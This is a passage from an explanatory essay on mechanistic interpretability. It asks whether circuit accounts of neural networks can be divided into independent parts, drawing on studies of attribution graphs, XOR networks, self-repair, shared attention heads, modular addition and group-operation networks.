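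$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later feature $t$. Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Finally, they prune the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the features and other nodes at the cost of about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

In one example, a model is given the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and it completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the last three words to features that promote that word's initial in the right position, and those features feed into others that promote "DAG".

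Because the attention weights and corrections come from one prompt, the graph does not establish how the model handles another. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adapted model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but may be far off elsewhere. The fixed attention weights are a particular problem because the graph does not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". We would need that information to predict how the model handles other names, such as "Uncle George".

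Collecting many graphs does not necessarily solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This may be due to the tool, since features generally became more specific as the researchers trained larger transcoders, so it isn't clear evidence that the model has a patchwork of ways to say "during". The researchers often group related features by hand, which adds to the twelve graphs a claim that the grouped features belong together. Some transcoder connections are the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these hard to interpret, with addition a partial exception.

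A replacement model might also reach the right output by different steps from the original model's. To check, the researchers altered features in the adapted model and made the corresponding changes in the original. The effects in the two models were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The researchers therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Other researchers can now make such graphs with an open library, which *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports testing on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

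### Many explanations of one small network

In large models, researchers look for one circuit that passes their tests, but they cannot check how many others would also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check this. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

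They first tried every possible circuit, running each as if it were the whole network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading was *consistent* if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it and matched the neuron's activation. The circuits averaged about 536 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543.

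An invented example shows how one circuit can have two readings. Suppose two neurons, A and B, have these activations, and the output is $2A - B$:

| Inputs equal to 1 | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If we count both 1 and 2 as "true" for A, and only 4 as "true" for B, we can read A as OR, B as AND, and the output as "A and not B". We can equally read A as AND, B as OR, and the output as "B and not A", since both readings fit every row.

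But the two readings differ on what should happen when we alter an activation. Suppose both inputs are 1 and we replace A's activation with the value it has when only one input is 1. The output becomes $2 \times 1 - 4 = -2$, which counts as 0 if we treat anything below one half as 0. On the first reading, A and B are both still true, so the output should be 0. On the second, A has become false while B is still true, so the output should be 1. The first reading is correct here and for every other swap of this kind.

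Méloux and colleagues used swaps like this in a second search, which started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. There are 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the depth of their network. For each of the two they tested, at least one way of matching the algorithm to neurons passed every swap, with 159 such matches in total. Swapping therefore did not single out one algorithm in the trained network, although it does in the invented example.

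The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can yet list them all.

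Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But the claim that a circuit can compute XOR by itself can be true of 85 circuits at once, as it was of both $C_1$ and $C_2$. The explanations conflict only when someone claims that a circuit is *the* way the network computes XOR.

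### Whether a division has to be unique

A unified explanation can be split if at least one way of dividing it succeeds, so having several is not a problem. But we must also be able to accept the parts of a division. If two incompatible readings of a circuit have equal support, neither can have a probability above one half, so neither is acceptable on Roche and Sober's threshold account. With a few hundred equally good rivals, each reading has a probability below 1 per cent. We might then be certain that a circuit produces a behaviour but unable to accept any particular account of how it does so.

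Rival readings can also make the parts of an account depend on each other. In the invented example, we can read A as either OR or AND and remain consistent, and the same is true of B. But if we take A from the first reading and B from the second, both neurons are OR, and no gate can compute XOR from two copies of OR. If consistency is our only evidence, we cannot decide what A does without deciding what B does. The swap test removes this dependence in the example because it rules out the second reading.

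None of this particularly favours unified explanations, because the algorithm for the whole XOR network was not unique either. Anyone who offers a single account of the network has to choose between the same rival explanations.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict or control the network, even if it isn't unique. They mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply is convincing when rival accounts predict the same results for every alteration researchers could make, since no experiment would then depend on which account they chose. It is much less convincing when the accounts match only on the network's outputs. Someone who wants to control the invented network by altering A needs the first reading, and the second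 will mislead her. A pragmatist therefore still has reason to run more interventions, even if she is content to stop before only one account is left.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between competing explanations, because it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation for using one more node. They suggest stricter criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

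### The rating of circuit methods on unification

Even a well-established circuit account may do little to connect one behaviour with another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate several interpretability methods against a list of explanatory virtues, and circuit methods score well on accuracy but poorly on unification. They observe that researchers focus mostly on single circuits and pay little attention to how circuits combine. When two related tasks share some components, researchers do not usually prefer explanations that show this. There are also few general principles about which circuits to expect in a network.

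The rating comes from a rubric, not an experiment. A method gets the lowest mark for unification if it gives no preference to a unified account over a collection of separate ones. This is a fair criticism of how researchers choose between explanations, but it does not establish that the separate accounts leave anything out, or that the networks contain any unity to be found. Researchers who study one circuit at a time can also notice connections. Wang and colleagues recognised the induction heads in their circuit because others had already described such heads. In this circuit, the heads help to mark the position of a name that the model should not repeat, instead of continuing a pattern.

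## Whether the circuits of one network work independently

A correct account of every circuit in a network may not be enough to predict what the network will do, because circuits can affect each other. The separate accounts come close to a full explanation if these effects are small. If the effects are large, the explanation also needs claims about how the circuits affect each other, and it matters whether someone could accept those claims separately.

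### Systems that nearly come apart

Herbert Simon described the middle ground in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is a building with solid walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the building starts out unevenly heated, the cubicles in a room soon reach about the same temperature, while the differences between rooms last much longer. To predict what happens in one room, we can ignore the other rooms in the short run and need only their average temperatures in the long run.

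The distinction between the short and the long run does not carry over neatly to a transformer, which runs each layer once per token, but the point about averages does. For example, the later layers of Llama that turn 14 into "February" depend on the neurons that do the addition, but we can explain what those layers do from the sum they receive, without knowing which neurons produced it.

William Wimsatt described a more extreme kind of independence. A property of a system is *aggregative* if it depends on what the parts are but not on how they are organised. He gives four conditions. First, the property stays the same if we rearrange the parts or swap them for similar ones. Second, it changes only in amount if we add or remove parts. Third, it does not depend on how we divide the system and put it back together. Fourth, the parts do not strengthen or weaken each other's effects. The mass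 of a heap of sand meets all four conditions. Volume often does not. For example, half a litre of water mixed with half a litre of alcohol makes less than a litre.

Hardly anything interesting that a network does is aggregative, and the same is true of most machines. The final state of a transformer is a sum of its components' outputs, but if we moved a head from layer 20 to layer 3, it would receive different inputs and add something different to the sum. We can still divide the explanation of a system that is not aggregative. A bicycle can carry a rider only when its parts are assembled, yet we can explain the brakes to someone who knows nothing about the gears. So near-decomposability would be enough, or almost enough, for circuit accounts, and aggregativity is not required.

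### Taking a network apart and putting it back together

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists and psychologists take systems apart, and described two strategies that philosophers now apply to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, define *decomposition* as breaking a phenomenon down into simpler functions and *localisation* as assigning each function to a part of the system. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, adds that one can decompose a system by its structure or by its functions, and that a full explanation eventually has to fit the two together. They often fit poorly in neural networks, because neurons and layers are easy to tell apart but a function may be spread across many of them.

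Kästner and Crook are best known in this debate for criticising a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which they think fails to show how an AI system works as a whole. The strategy is to choose a separate explanation method for each system, user and question, so their criticism is not aimed at circuit accounts. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision to estimate which features of the input mattered. Another identifies a change to a rejected loan application that would have led to its approval.

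CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label as important does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. These neurons explain the mistake, and knowing about them would have allowed someone to predict it.

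Kästner and Crook therefore propose mechanistic interpretability as a remedy rather than criticise it. But they also say that mechanistic research is distinguished by how it coordinates its methods, not by the methods themselves, and that results from separate methods often remain unconnected. Much the same complaint would apply to a collection of circuit accounts that nobody had tried to connect.

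Mechanists answer with a third step, *recomposition*, in which researchers rebuild the system from what they have learned about its parts. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge filters feed detectors of rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and early curves, which feed curve detectors. The researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow this description, and the network responded to test images much as the original did.

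This is a demanding test, because someone who had misunderstood how the parts fit together would probably have built something that did not detect curves. It shows that the researchers understood one circuit, including the connections inside it. Rebuilding a network from many circuits would also depend on the connections between them. Kästner and Crook regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and do not claim that every network can be decomposed this well. They think the only way to find out how far a particular network can be decomposed is to try.

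### What single ablations hide

To measure the degree, we can compare what happens when we remove two components together with what happens when we remove each alone. Let $d_A$ be the drop in accuracy from removing A, $d_B$ the drop from removing B, and $d_{AB}$ the drop from removing both. The *interaction* between them is

$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - (d_A + d_B).$$

It is zero if the two drops simply add up. In the following invented cases, the intact model has an accuracy of 0.9.

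| Case | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 − (0.10 + 0.30) = 0 |
| Redundancy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.70 − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.60 |
| Joint necessity | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 − (0.70 + 0.70) = −0.70 |

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of an output that needs only one of two components, A and B. Because either one is enough, ablating one at a time lowers accuracy only slightly. A researcher who adds up the two small drops will expect an accuracy of 0.80 with both ablated, but the actual accuracy is 0.20. She would miss most of what A and B do by ablating them only one at a time.

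With joint necessity she makes the opposite mistake. Each component seems to be responsible for the entire 0.70, so A and B together seem to be responsible for 1.40, which is more accuracy than the model has. The single ablations don't show that A and B contribute to the same 0.70. They also don't show whether A passes its result to B, or whether A and B separately compute two things that a third component needs. Removing both doesn't settle this, since the accuracy is 0.20 whether we remove A, B or both. To find out, a researcher needs something like path patching, which can alter only what A sends to B.

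An interaction can also result from the choice of metric. Suppose that the right answer leads its rival by 3 logits, and that A and B each add 2 logits to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both changes the lead to −1, so the model answers incorrectly. On this prompt, the drops in accuracy from removing A, B and both are 0, 0 and 1, which is a large interaction. The drops in the logit lead are 2, 2 and 4, so the separate effects add up to the joint effect and there is no interaction. A researcher who knows what each component adds to the logits, and that the highest logit wins, can work out the joint result without observing it. So it is worth checking whether an interaction disappears on another scale before concluding that two components depend on each other.

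### Components that compensate for each other

In the logit example, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. Researchers have also found components that change what they do when another component is missing, and they call this *self-repair*. The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit are an example.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues found a broader version in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could have explained the backups. They also found that most layers were only loosely coupled, in that ablating one layer affected only a few of the later ones, which is closer to what we would expect from Simon's picture.

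In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of prompts written for one task. They found self-repair there too, but later components usually restored only part of the lost effect. The amount restored varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the later components overcorrected.

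Part of this repair comes from the final rescaling step. Removing a head's contribution can shorten the residual stream's vector, and the rescaling then magnifies whatever remains. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. The rescaling works the same way whichever head is missing, so a single separate claim, with its own evidence, can describe it. But if a set of neurons responds to the absence of one particular head, an account of those neurons has to mention that head.

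### Heads that serve several tasks

Circuits can also be connected by sharing components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model in which Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit. The first is the indirect-object task. In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

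Using path patching, Merullo and colleagues found that the model handles both tasks in a similar way. Some heads detect a repeated word, which is a name in one task and the object in question in the other. Other heads use this information to direct the mover heads, which copy a word into the output. This middle step differs between the tasks. With names, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. With colours, *content gatherer heads* collect information about which object the question is about and steer the mover heads towards its colour.

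Of the 32 heads in at least one of the circuits, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were only in the circuit for names, and three content gatherers were only in the circuit for colours.

To check whether any two circuits would overlap this much, Merullo and colleagues looked at two further tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a later year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three (17 per cent) were also in the indirect-object circuit and four (22 per cent) were in the colour circuit. In the other task, the model names a country's capital, and four of 16 components (25 per cent) overlapped with both circuits. These percentages are shares of one circuit, whereas the 78 per cent is a share of two circuits combined, so they are not strictly comparable. As a share of one circuit, the overlap between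 the indirect-object and colour circuits would be 86 to 89 per cent.

However, Merullo and colleagues knew the colour task from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to need a similar strategy, so it was not a random choice. The result shows that two tasks with different wording can share most of a circuit, but not how often this happens.

Induction heads are the clearest case of wide reuse. They continue patterns by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the task about years, they attend from the "17" at the end of the prompt to the "32" that followed the first "17", which supplies the number the answer has to exceed. Three of these heads also contribute to the tasks about names and colours. They perform the same operation in each task, but how the result is used depends on which other components receive it.

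### Testing a shared part

GPT-2 medium gets the colour right only 49.6 per cent of the time, although it always names one of the three colours listed. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours, so they do not help the model choose. If the inhibition heads and movers form a unit that works the same way in both tasks, directing the inhibition heads' signal at the wrong colours should stop the movers from attending to those colours.

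The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. As predicted, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, and on average they contributed about three times as much to the right answer. This method cannot improve the model in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. But it is good evidence that an account of the heads in one task correctly predicts what they will do in another.

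Merullo and colleagues also report what happened when they altered the two kinds of head separately, so we can calculate an interaction from their results, using gains in place of drops:

| Heads altered | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | – |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% | 28.5 |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% | 31.9 |
| Both | 93.7% | 44.1 |

The interaction is 44.1 − (28.5 + 31.9), or −16.3 points. If the gains had added up, accuracy would have reached 110 per cent, so the 100 per cent limit accounts for at least 10 of the 16.3 points. The rest may come from prompts that either alteration alone can correct. Adding the separate gains would overestimate the joint effect, but these results give little sign that the two kinds of head depend on each other in any deeper way.

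The two tasks seem to share fewer of their most important heads in larger models. In a preliminary check, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most directly affected the output in each task. Five of the ten were the same in GPT-2 Large, and none were in GPT-2 XL. Yet at least four of the ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers in the colour task, though they were not among the most important heads there. Larger models may have several sets of components that can do the same job. If so, two circuit accounts might list entirely different heads and still describe the same procedure, and comparing the lists would not reveal this.

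### Combining circuits

If circuits are building blocks, researchers should be able to combine two of them into a working circuit. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this in *Circuit Compositions* on a transformer with 58 million parameters that they had trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Six operations take one string. For example, *copy* outputs the string unchanged, *echo* repeats its last symbol, *swap* exchanges its first and last symbols, and *reverse* outputs it backwards. The other four take two strings and, for example, join them or delete one.

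To find the circuit for an operation, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask that keeps some of the model's activations and replaces the others with their averages. The training favours masks that preserve the model's output and keep as few activations as possible. They tested the method on small networks compiled from hand-written programs, where they knew the correct circuits, and it recovered every neuron.

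In the trained model, the circuits for all six single-string operations scored over 0.94 for faithfulness on their own tasks, where 1 means the same output probabilities as the full model. The circuits for *echo*, *swap* and *repeat* (which outputs the string twice) also did well at copying, as expected, since copying is a large part of what they do. Mondorf and colleagues also report combining circuits with set operations, such as taking every component in either of two circuits, and that the resulting circuits accounted for the model's behaviour on tasks the original ones did not cover.

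This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a network piece by piece, though the model is small and its tasks were designed to be built out of each other. The method also leaves out Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, so it can miss idle backups and the interactions involved in self-repair. And researchers could not have known from a list of what each circuit does on its own task that two of them would combine into a third.

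### Sparse networks and a shared space

Researchers can also try to make circuits more separate during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything not needed for a simple task. The remaining circuit was much smaller than in an ordinary network of similar ability, and often simple enough to understand connection by connection. The sparsity made the models less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their results show that a network can be trained to have small, understandable circuits, but they are weaker evidence about networks trained without this constraint.

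Evidence for a shared hub comes from a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is the main subject of Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the residual stream that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers call the space of such small combinations of directions the *J-space*.

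The researchers tested whether different processes use the same representation by giving the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. They made the same change for every prompt, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The researchers cannot tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or whether their method fails to find the right directions for them.

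Other processes don't seem to need the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active directions at every position, over a wide enough range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does.

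The parts of the network outside the J-space may not consist of independent circuits. A task that the network can still do without the J-space does not depend on it, but may still share circuits with other tasks. The researchers note that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-space.

A hub also doesn't count against separate accounts of the processes that use it. One account can describe a process that finds the capital of whichever country is in the J-space, and another can describe a process that finds that country's language. Each correctly predicts what happens when someone puts China there, without relying on the other. This resembles Simon's building, where we need only a summary of what is happening in the other rooms. The limited size of the J-space is more of a problem. If two processes need it at the same time, one might crowd out the other, and an account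 of either process alone would not predict this. The researchers saw some competition for the space but are unsure how sharp it is.

One of their experiments also shows how to trace a dependence that separate interventions miss. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without naming it. The researchers split the model's representation of such unstated steps into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Replacing the inside part with another concept's changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, and replacing the outside part did so in 28 per cent. When the researchers replaced the outside part but held the inside part at its original value, the figure fell to 6 per cent, which shows that most of the outside part's effect had gone through the inside part.

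### Sharing a component and interacting

Two circuits can share a component without interacting. If separate accounts of how Llama handles months and weekdays both list the same 28 neurons that perform addition, a researcher can infer from them that disabling these neurons will disrupt both tasks, without needing a unified account.

The two accounts do not have entirely separate support, because a test of the shared inhibition heads on names gave Merullo and colleagues a reason to expect something about colours. As with Llama's neurons, this can be fixed by making one separate claim about what the shared heads do.

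Circuits can also interact without sharing anything, as a main circuit and its backup may do. If one account contains only the claim that the main circuit produces the answer, and the other only the claim that the backup does nothing on ordinary prompts, the two together do not imply that the model will still answer correctly when someone removes the main circuit. To imply this, the second account must also contain the claim that the backup becomes active when the main circuit is inactive. That addition gives the accounts Votsis's third kind of connection.

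The explanation may still be splittable after this addition. In the redundancy case above, a researcher who has never removed A or B alone could remove both together and find that accuracy falls to 0.20. She would then have enough evidence to accept the claim about the pair but not the separate claims about A and B, so the claim about the pair has independent support by Friedman's test.

There may be too many such claims to test. A circuit of 26 heads, like the one for indirect objects, has 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three. In a nearly decomposable network, almost all the interactions within these pairs and groups are close to zero, so a list of circuits with a few exceptions would describe the network's behaviour. If most of the interactions are large, a complete list of separate claims still exists, but nobody could test more than a fraction of it. Researchers would accept the rest only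 because it followed from a general account of how the heads respond to each other. If Friedman's test counts only the evidence that people have, those claims would not be independent of that account.

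## Modular addition and group operations as test cases

In a small network trained on a single mathematical task, researchers can run every possible input and inspect every weight. This brings them much closer to testing every interaction, which nobody can do in a large language model. The task they have studied most is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed modulus $p$, as hours do on a clock. With $p = 113$, for example, 100 + 20 is 7.

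Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. They first reported it in 2022, in a two-layer transformer. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some suspected it occurred only in transformers until others found it in different kinds of network.

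### Addition by rotation

The trained network places each number on several circles. On the circle of *frequency* $k$, each step from one number to the next covers $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding $a$ and $b$ means adding their angles, but the network only has the coordinates of the two points, which are cosines and sines. It can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ is the angle of $b$, then

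$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi.$$

The attention heads and neurons compute approximations of these expressions. The final step combines them into a logit for each candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency $k$. If $c$ is the right answer, every cosine is 1, the highest value it can have.

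In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough to identify the right answer, because 113 is prime and no wrong answer gives a cosine of exactly 1, but some come very close. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, this wrong answer would score about 1.4, against 5 for the right one.

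The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the error on test pairs fell, so the remaining 5 per cent seems to be mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network noticeably worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The researchers also found ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that carry the result to the logits. Removing these directions made the network do worse than assigning every answer the same probability.

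They could also watch the algorithm form. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its answers to unseen pairs were still poor. Its accuracy jumped in the last phase, as it shed its memorised answers. For thousands of passes, the network therefore contained two solutions, and neither fully explained its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which the two solutions compete and one gives the same performance with smaller weights. The theory correctly predicted that grokking could also be partial or reverse.

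### One algorithm or five circuits

Nanda and colleagues say the network solves their task with a single circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which shares two authors with that study, describes the algorithm as a "family of k independent circuits" and says a network may use any selection of them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise says that earlier studies all found disjoint circuits for different frequencies. The single-circuit and multiple-circuit descriptions both fit the formula, which is one rule and also a sum with a separate term for each frequency.

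The network's neurons divide similarly. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to one frequency, meaning that a simple function of that frequency explains over 85 per cent of their variation. The 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine at that frequency. A researcher could therefore write five circuit accounts, one for each frequency, describing which neurons use it and what they add to the logits. Each account has separate evidence, because Nanda and colleagues checked the ten directions one at a time and found that the predicted sine or cosine explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation.

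The composition rule is that the five contributions add up. This follows from the network's architecture, because its last step is a matrix multiplication. Anyone who knows the five frequencies, their weights and the architecture can therefore write down the whole formula. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the rule for combining the two pathways it uses for sums has to be discovered separately.

The division is imperfect. The other 79 neurons fall short of the 85 per cent threshold, and two of the four attention heads mainly strengthen the signal from the inputs, so the accounts of all five frequencies may have to mention them. But when Nanda and colleagues kept only the predicted sines and cosines in the neurons' activations, the error fell by 77 per cent, so the rest of the neurons' activity does not help with addition.

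The single rule is more useful for explaining other networks. Retraining the same network from a different random start will probably produce different frequencies, in which case the five circuit accounts will not apply to the new network. The rule will still apply if we leave $k$ blank, as in one of Kitcher's patterns. This adds content about many networks, but it does not show that the explanation of the first network cannot be split.

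### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that some networks do modular addition differently. They called the algorithm above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Both begin by placing the numbers on circles. A clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. A pizza simply averages the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left[\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right],$$

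where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, which is what the network needs. The factor in front of it depends on the difference between the inputs, and it nearly vanishes when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle.

Suppose a pizza network used the same five frequencies. Two numbers that differ by 4 are almost opposite each other at frequency 14, so their average has a length of only 0.014 and carries very little information about their sum. At frequency 35, its length is 0.73. Each circuit in a pizza network is therefore weak on certain pairs, and the network has to rely on the other circuits for those. Removing one circuit could do little damage on most pairs and a lot on a few. Separate accounts of the circuits can still predict this, as long as each includes the factor that depends on the difference between the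 two numbers.

The clock and pizza algorithms are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in the outputs of an artificial example of the pizza algorithm, and that the pizza formula accounts for the same share in an artificial clock. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also tried the rival formula. A better test is whether the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues' measure of this is near 1 when the difference hardly matters, and they reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained with several different learning rules, all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the clock side.

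Zhong and colleagues also found that one network can contain both clock and pizza circuits. The claim that such a network adds by the clock algorithm would be false, but a list of the algorithm used for each frequency could be true. A unified explanation could cover both kinds of circuit, but it would have to specify which frequencies use which algorithm, and so would include that list.

### Rival accounts of permutations

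Modular addition is an example of a *group operation*. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. One element leaves the others unchanged, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the placement of brackets doesn't affect the result. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group. We combine two rearrangements by doing one after the other, which gives another rearrangement. Unlike in modular addition, the order can change the result.

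Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements of five cards. They proposed that the networks use a *representation* of the group of rearrangements, which assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate $c$. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, which is largest when $c$ is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

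In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits. Using only those two reduced the test error by 70 per cent, and removing the rest of the logits' variation did no harm. But they did not work out how the neurons multiply the matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. On their account, a typical neuron checks where one card ends up after two shuffles. A card that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when the first shuffle moves it to the middle place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1. The neuron gives each possible middle place a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the number for one shuffle from the number for the other. The result is zero if the middle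 places match.

If they do not match, the neuron fires when the result is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires when it is negative. Together they detect that the card did not go from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such pairs of places, and knowing the answer for all of them identifies the whole rearrangement. Each pair picks out a *coset*, the set formed by combining one rearrangement with every member of a smaller group inside the larger one. Other neurons use different cosets, including at least two in every network that tracked whether the rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps.

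Multiplying matrices and checking for cosets are different procedures, so the two accounts cannot both be right about how the network computes its answer. Stander and colleagues said that being confident about one's conclusions was "incredibly difficult" even in a setting this simple.

### A unified account and its proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams were right about individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and its input weights are nearly constant on certain cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

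The new account starts from a small set of points that the group's matrices rearrange among themselves. For five cards, the simplest useful set has five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each rearrangement of the cards rearranges the points in the same way. For inputs $x$ and $y$ and a candidate answer $z$, a circuit built on these points contributes

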